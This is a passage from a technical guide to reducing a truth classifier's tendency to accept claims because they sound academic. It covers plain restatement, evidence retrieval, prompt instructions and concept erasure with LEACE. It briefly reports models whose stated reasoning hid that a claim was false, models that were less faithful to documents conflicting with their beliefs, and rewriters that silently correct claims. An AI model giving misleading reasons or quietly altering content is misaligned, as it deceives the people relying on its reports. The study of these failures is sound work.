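These are some ways a rewriter could treat the knuckle claim:

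| Restatement | Change | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| If you crack your knuckles a lot, you get arthritis in your hands. | Wording only | The classifier judges the original claim. |
| Cracking your knuckles may contribute to arthritis. | Added hedge | The claim is harder to reject. |
| Some researchers claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. | Added attribution | The classifier may accept a true statement about researchers. |
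| Cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis. | Silent correction | The classifier accepts it, and the false original passes as true. |

A little arithmetic shows how many silent corrections would cancel the benefit of restating. Let r be the share of false claims that the rewriter corrects. The classifier in the matched-pair example accepts 80% of true plain claims and 12% of false ones, so

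false acceptance rate = 12% × (1 − r) + 80% × r

This equals the original 30% when r is about 26%. If r were 46.9%, it would be 44%, so the developer would have done better to keep the academic wording.

The pipeline therefore needs to check that the original and the restatement imply each other. A one-way check can miss a change in hedging, because "causes arthritis" implies "may cause arthritis" but not the reverse. It also helps to have the classifier judge both versions and to send the claim to a person if the verdicts differ. Either the style or a change in meaning could explain the difference, and a person can usually tell which.

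Plain wording should also be as familiar as possible, because unfamiliar wording made true and false statements harder to separate in tests by Haller and colleagues.

### Checking the claim against sources

A system can search for documents and check whether they support a claim, instead of relying only on what a classifier learned in training. The claim's style should then matter less, because the system compares the claim with evidence. For example, a search might find a study in which habitual knuckle crackers had no more arthritis than other people. That finding contradicts the claim that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, however the claim is worded.

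A classifier may not use the evidence it is given, as BERT's weak results on the rewritten FEVER claims showed. Someone who can't retrain the classifier has to test for this, for example by keeping the claim and swapping the evidence.

*The Warrant Gap* (2026), which tested fact-checking systems on several datasets including the scientific claims of SciFact, argues that a correct verdict often doesn't show that the cited evidence justifies the claim. Metropolitansky and Larson give an example from politics. A text describes a man named Miller as the architect of an immigration policy, but the extracted claim says only that Miller "has been described as an architect". A search could then return a page about a building architect of the same name, which would support the claim even though it describes a different person. In their tests, 7–8% of the claims extracted by Claimify were supported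 when the same claims with full context were not.

The effect on false acceptance depends heavily on what the search finds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it finds a page repeating the false claim in 20% of cases, and that the system accepts 90% of these claims and 5% of the others. The false acceptance rate is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5% = 22%

If such pages turn up in half of all cases, the figure rises to 47.5%. This is a realistic worry in medicine, where a language model can write a plausible abstract for a false claim. A system that trusts a page because it looks like a journal article is still influenced by style, but now by the style of the evidence instead of the claim.

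It isn't certain that models trust pages because they sound scientific. When Wan, Wallace and Klein showed models two conflicting passages, scientific references made little difference to which one the models followed. But *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models objected less to false statements attributed to a textbook than to the same kind of statements attributed to a friend.

A model's own beliefs can also interfere. Zahraei and colleagues also had models classify whether a document supported a claim, contradicted it or did neither. On safety topics, 19 open models were on average 33 points less faithful to documents that conflicted with their beliefs. This may protect a system from a fake abstract, but it may also prevent a good study from correcting a model's mistake.

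Some precautions take little work. The developer can choose sources without regard to their prose, such as from a fixed list of journals and medical bodies, and check that each article exists and has not been retracted. Searching for both everyday and technical terms, such as "knuckle" and "metacarpophalangeal", should find a wider range of pages, and the system should look for evidence both for and against the claim. To test whether the style of the evidence matters, the developer can give the system the same false finding in a plain document and in an academic one.

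### Warnings, reasons and roles in the prompt

The easiest remedy is to change the instructions, for example by adding "Technical terms, a formal tone and citations are not evidence that a claim is true." Tests of related instructions suggest that the effect will depend on the model.

| Instruction | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on the claims, or on whether they can be verified | Judging celebrity news | No reliable improvement |
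| Act as an expert fact-checker | Judging celebrity news | Half of the errors corrected for DeepSeek-V3.2, few for GPT-5.2 |
| Report the source faithfully | Summarising documents | Better for ten of fifteen models, worse for five |
| Reason before answering | Summarising documents | Llama-3.1-70B's gap in faithfulness rose from 26.1 to 40.7 points |
| Work step by step | Summarising science | No significant effect |
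| Avoid inaccuracies | Summarising science | More overgeneralisation |

The first two rows come from Lai, the next two from Zahraei and colleagues, and the last two from Peters and Chin-Yee. Only Lai tested judgments of whether a claim is true. Reasoning could well help a model judge a claim even if it makes the model less accurate at reporting what a document says.

An instruction can also have unintended side effects. Gemma-3 12B often reported a false claim correctly and added a separate disclaimer. The prompt for faithfulness forbade it to add its own knowledge or opinions, which ruled out disclaimers, and its faithfulness on social topics fell by 26.3 points. A warning about style could similarly make a model more likely to judge any claim in academic prose false.

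Asking a model for its reasons doesn't reveal how style influenced its judgment. When GPT-4o changed a claim in its summary, its reasoning typically discussed structure or style and never mentioned that the claim was false. A model that accepts a claim because of its wording could just as easily give a more acceptable reason.

Asking a model directly for a verdict seems worthwhile. *Pushback in a Haystack* reports that models objected to false statements more often when the user asked them to verify the statements than when the user was looking for information. The difference varied between models and was smaller for Qwen 3.5.

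### Erasing style from activations

Probes hardly respond to instructions, but they allow a more direct approach. Concept erasure changes the activations so that a classifier can no longer read a chosen property from them. One of the older methods, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, describe. It trains a linear classifier to predict the property, here academic style, and removes the direction **w** that the classifier uses:

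**h** → **h** − **w**(**w** · **h**)/|**w**|²

It then trains a new classifier on the result and repeats the process until no linear classifier can predict the style.

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) gives a one-step method for removing linearly readable style information from a model's activations. It proves that no linear classifier can predict the style label better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the activations have zero covariance with the label. With two styles, this means that academic and plain texts have the same average activations. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score at the group's average activation, so both groups also get the same average score.

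Many transformations meet this condition, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least. For a label with two values it is

r(**h**) = **h** − **c** × [**c**ᵀΣ⁻¹(**h** − **μ**)] / [**c**ᵀΣ⁻¹**c**]

where **μ** is the average of the activations, Σ their covariance matrix, and **c** their covariance with the style label. The covariance of r(**h**) with the label is **c** − **c** × (**c**ᵀΣ⁻¹**c**)/(**c**ᵀΣ⁻¹**c**), which is zero.

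The trouble starts if style and truth go together in the data used to fit the eraser. In the two-by-two grid, 90% of the academic texts are true and 10% of the plain ones. Let **s** again be the shift in activations from plain to academic and **t** the shift from false to true. The averages of the two styles then differ by **s** + 0.8**t**, so part of what LEACE treats as style is truth. After erasure the averages must be equal, which means that the new shifts satisfy

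**s**′ + 0.8**t**′ = 0, or **s**′ = −0.8**t**′

Either the truth signal disappears along with style, or academic wording now counts *against* a claim. If a probe gives true claims 5 points more than false ones, it has to take 4 points off for academic wording:

| | Plain | Academic |
|---|---|---|
| True | 5 | 1 |
| False | 0 | −4 |

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable whenever the two labels are associated. They also derive its cost. If the scores form bell curves of equal width, with true and false claims of the same style Δ standard deviations apart, then

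P(true academic claim scores above false plain claim) = Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. β is the difference in the share of true texts between the two styles, which is 0.8 in the grid. For Δ = 2, the probability is 61%, compared with 92% if β were zero. Such pairs make up 81% of all true–false pairs in the grid, so the overall AUC drops from 0.92 to about 0.67.

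On a balanced grid, β is zero, so the averages differ only by **s** and the conflict disappears. Matched pairs are ideal for fitting the eraser because each claim appears once in each style, so truth can't correlate with style. Erasing style may still remove some information about truth if **s** and **t** overlap.

He and colleagues also propose a version for unbalanced data, TC-LEACE. It removes the covariance with style separately among true texts and among false texts, which preserves the difference between the two groups. They tested it on images, not text. In one chest X-ray dataset, 88% of images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without, an imbalance close to the one in the grid. Ordinary LEACE made collapsed lungs harder to detect, and TC-LEACE recovered most of the loss. But TC-LEACE needs enough examples in every cell, and 50 false academic texts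 are few for a model with thousands of activations.

Holstege and colleagues offer another variant, SPLICE, which keeps the covariance between the activations and the label of interest but doesn't resolve the conflict on unbalanced data. They also show that SPLICE and LEACE lead to identical predictions after refitting an ordinary linear classifier without a penalty on its weights. So the choice between them matters mainly for a probe that can't be refitted.

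After linear erasure, a nonlinear classifier, such as Haller's three-layer network, may still recover the style. The guarantee also holds only for the texts used to fit the eraser, and the error on new texts grows as the number of activations increases relative to the number of texts. Even with balanced data, style may remain readable among true claims or among false ones, because opposite differences in the two groups can cancel in the average.

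Erasing style at one layer may not be enough if the model's own answer is the verdict. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of spatial extent and found that, after the next attention step, a linear classifier could read the measure almost as well as before the erasure. Belrose and colleagues' "concept scrubbing" applies LEACE at every layer for this reason. A probe avoids this problem if style is erased directly from its input.

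### Choosing a remedy and testing it again

The choice depends mostly on what the developer can change:

| Classifier and access | Remedy to try first | What to add to the matched-pair test |
|---|---|---|
| Language model behind an interface | A direct request for a verdict, then evidence from chosen sources | The same prompt and session for both versions |
| Finished detector | Plain restatement with a two-way check of meaning | Plain texts by people, in case the detector reacts to machine-written text |
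| System that already retrieves evidence | A fixed list of sources | The same evidence in plain and academic wording |
| Probe that somebody can refit | Refitting on balanced data | Claims that played no part in the refit |
| Probe that has to stay as it is | LEACE fitted on matched pairs | New claims, with the probe's usual cut-off |

Plain restatement also suits a language model accessed through an interface, but only if the rewriter passes the check on false claims. If the developer can change the weights of the detector or model, the retraining methods are a better place to start, because they don't add a rewriting step that could fail on any new claim.

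The test should run on the whole system, including the rewriter, the search and the prompt. Restatement should make the two versions of a claim nearly identical before they reach the classifier, so any remaining changes in the verdict probably come from the rewriter. A person should still read a sample of the restated false claims, because a rewriter that corrected both versions would also leave the verdict unchanged between them.

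The pairs of true claims will show whether a strict prompt, or an eraser fitted on unbalanced data, has merely made the system reject academic prose. The effect of a prompt varies so much between models that the developer has to repeat the test whenever the provider replaces the model.
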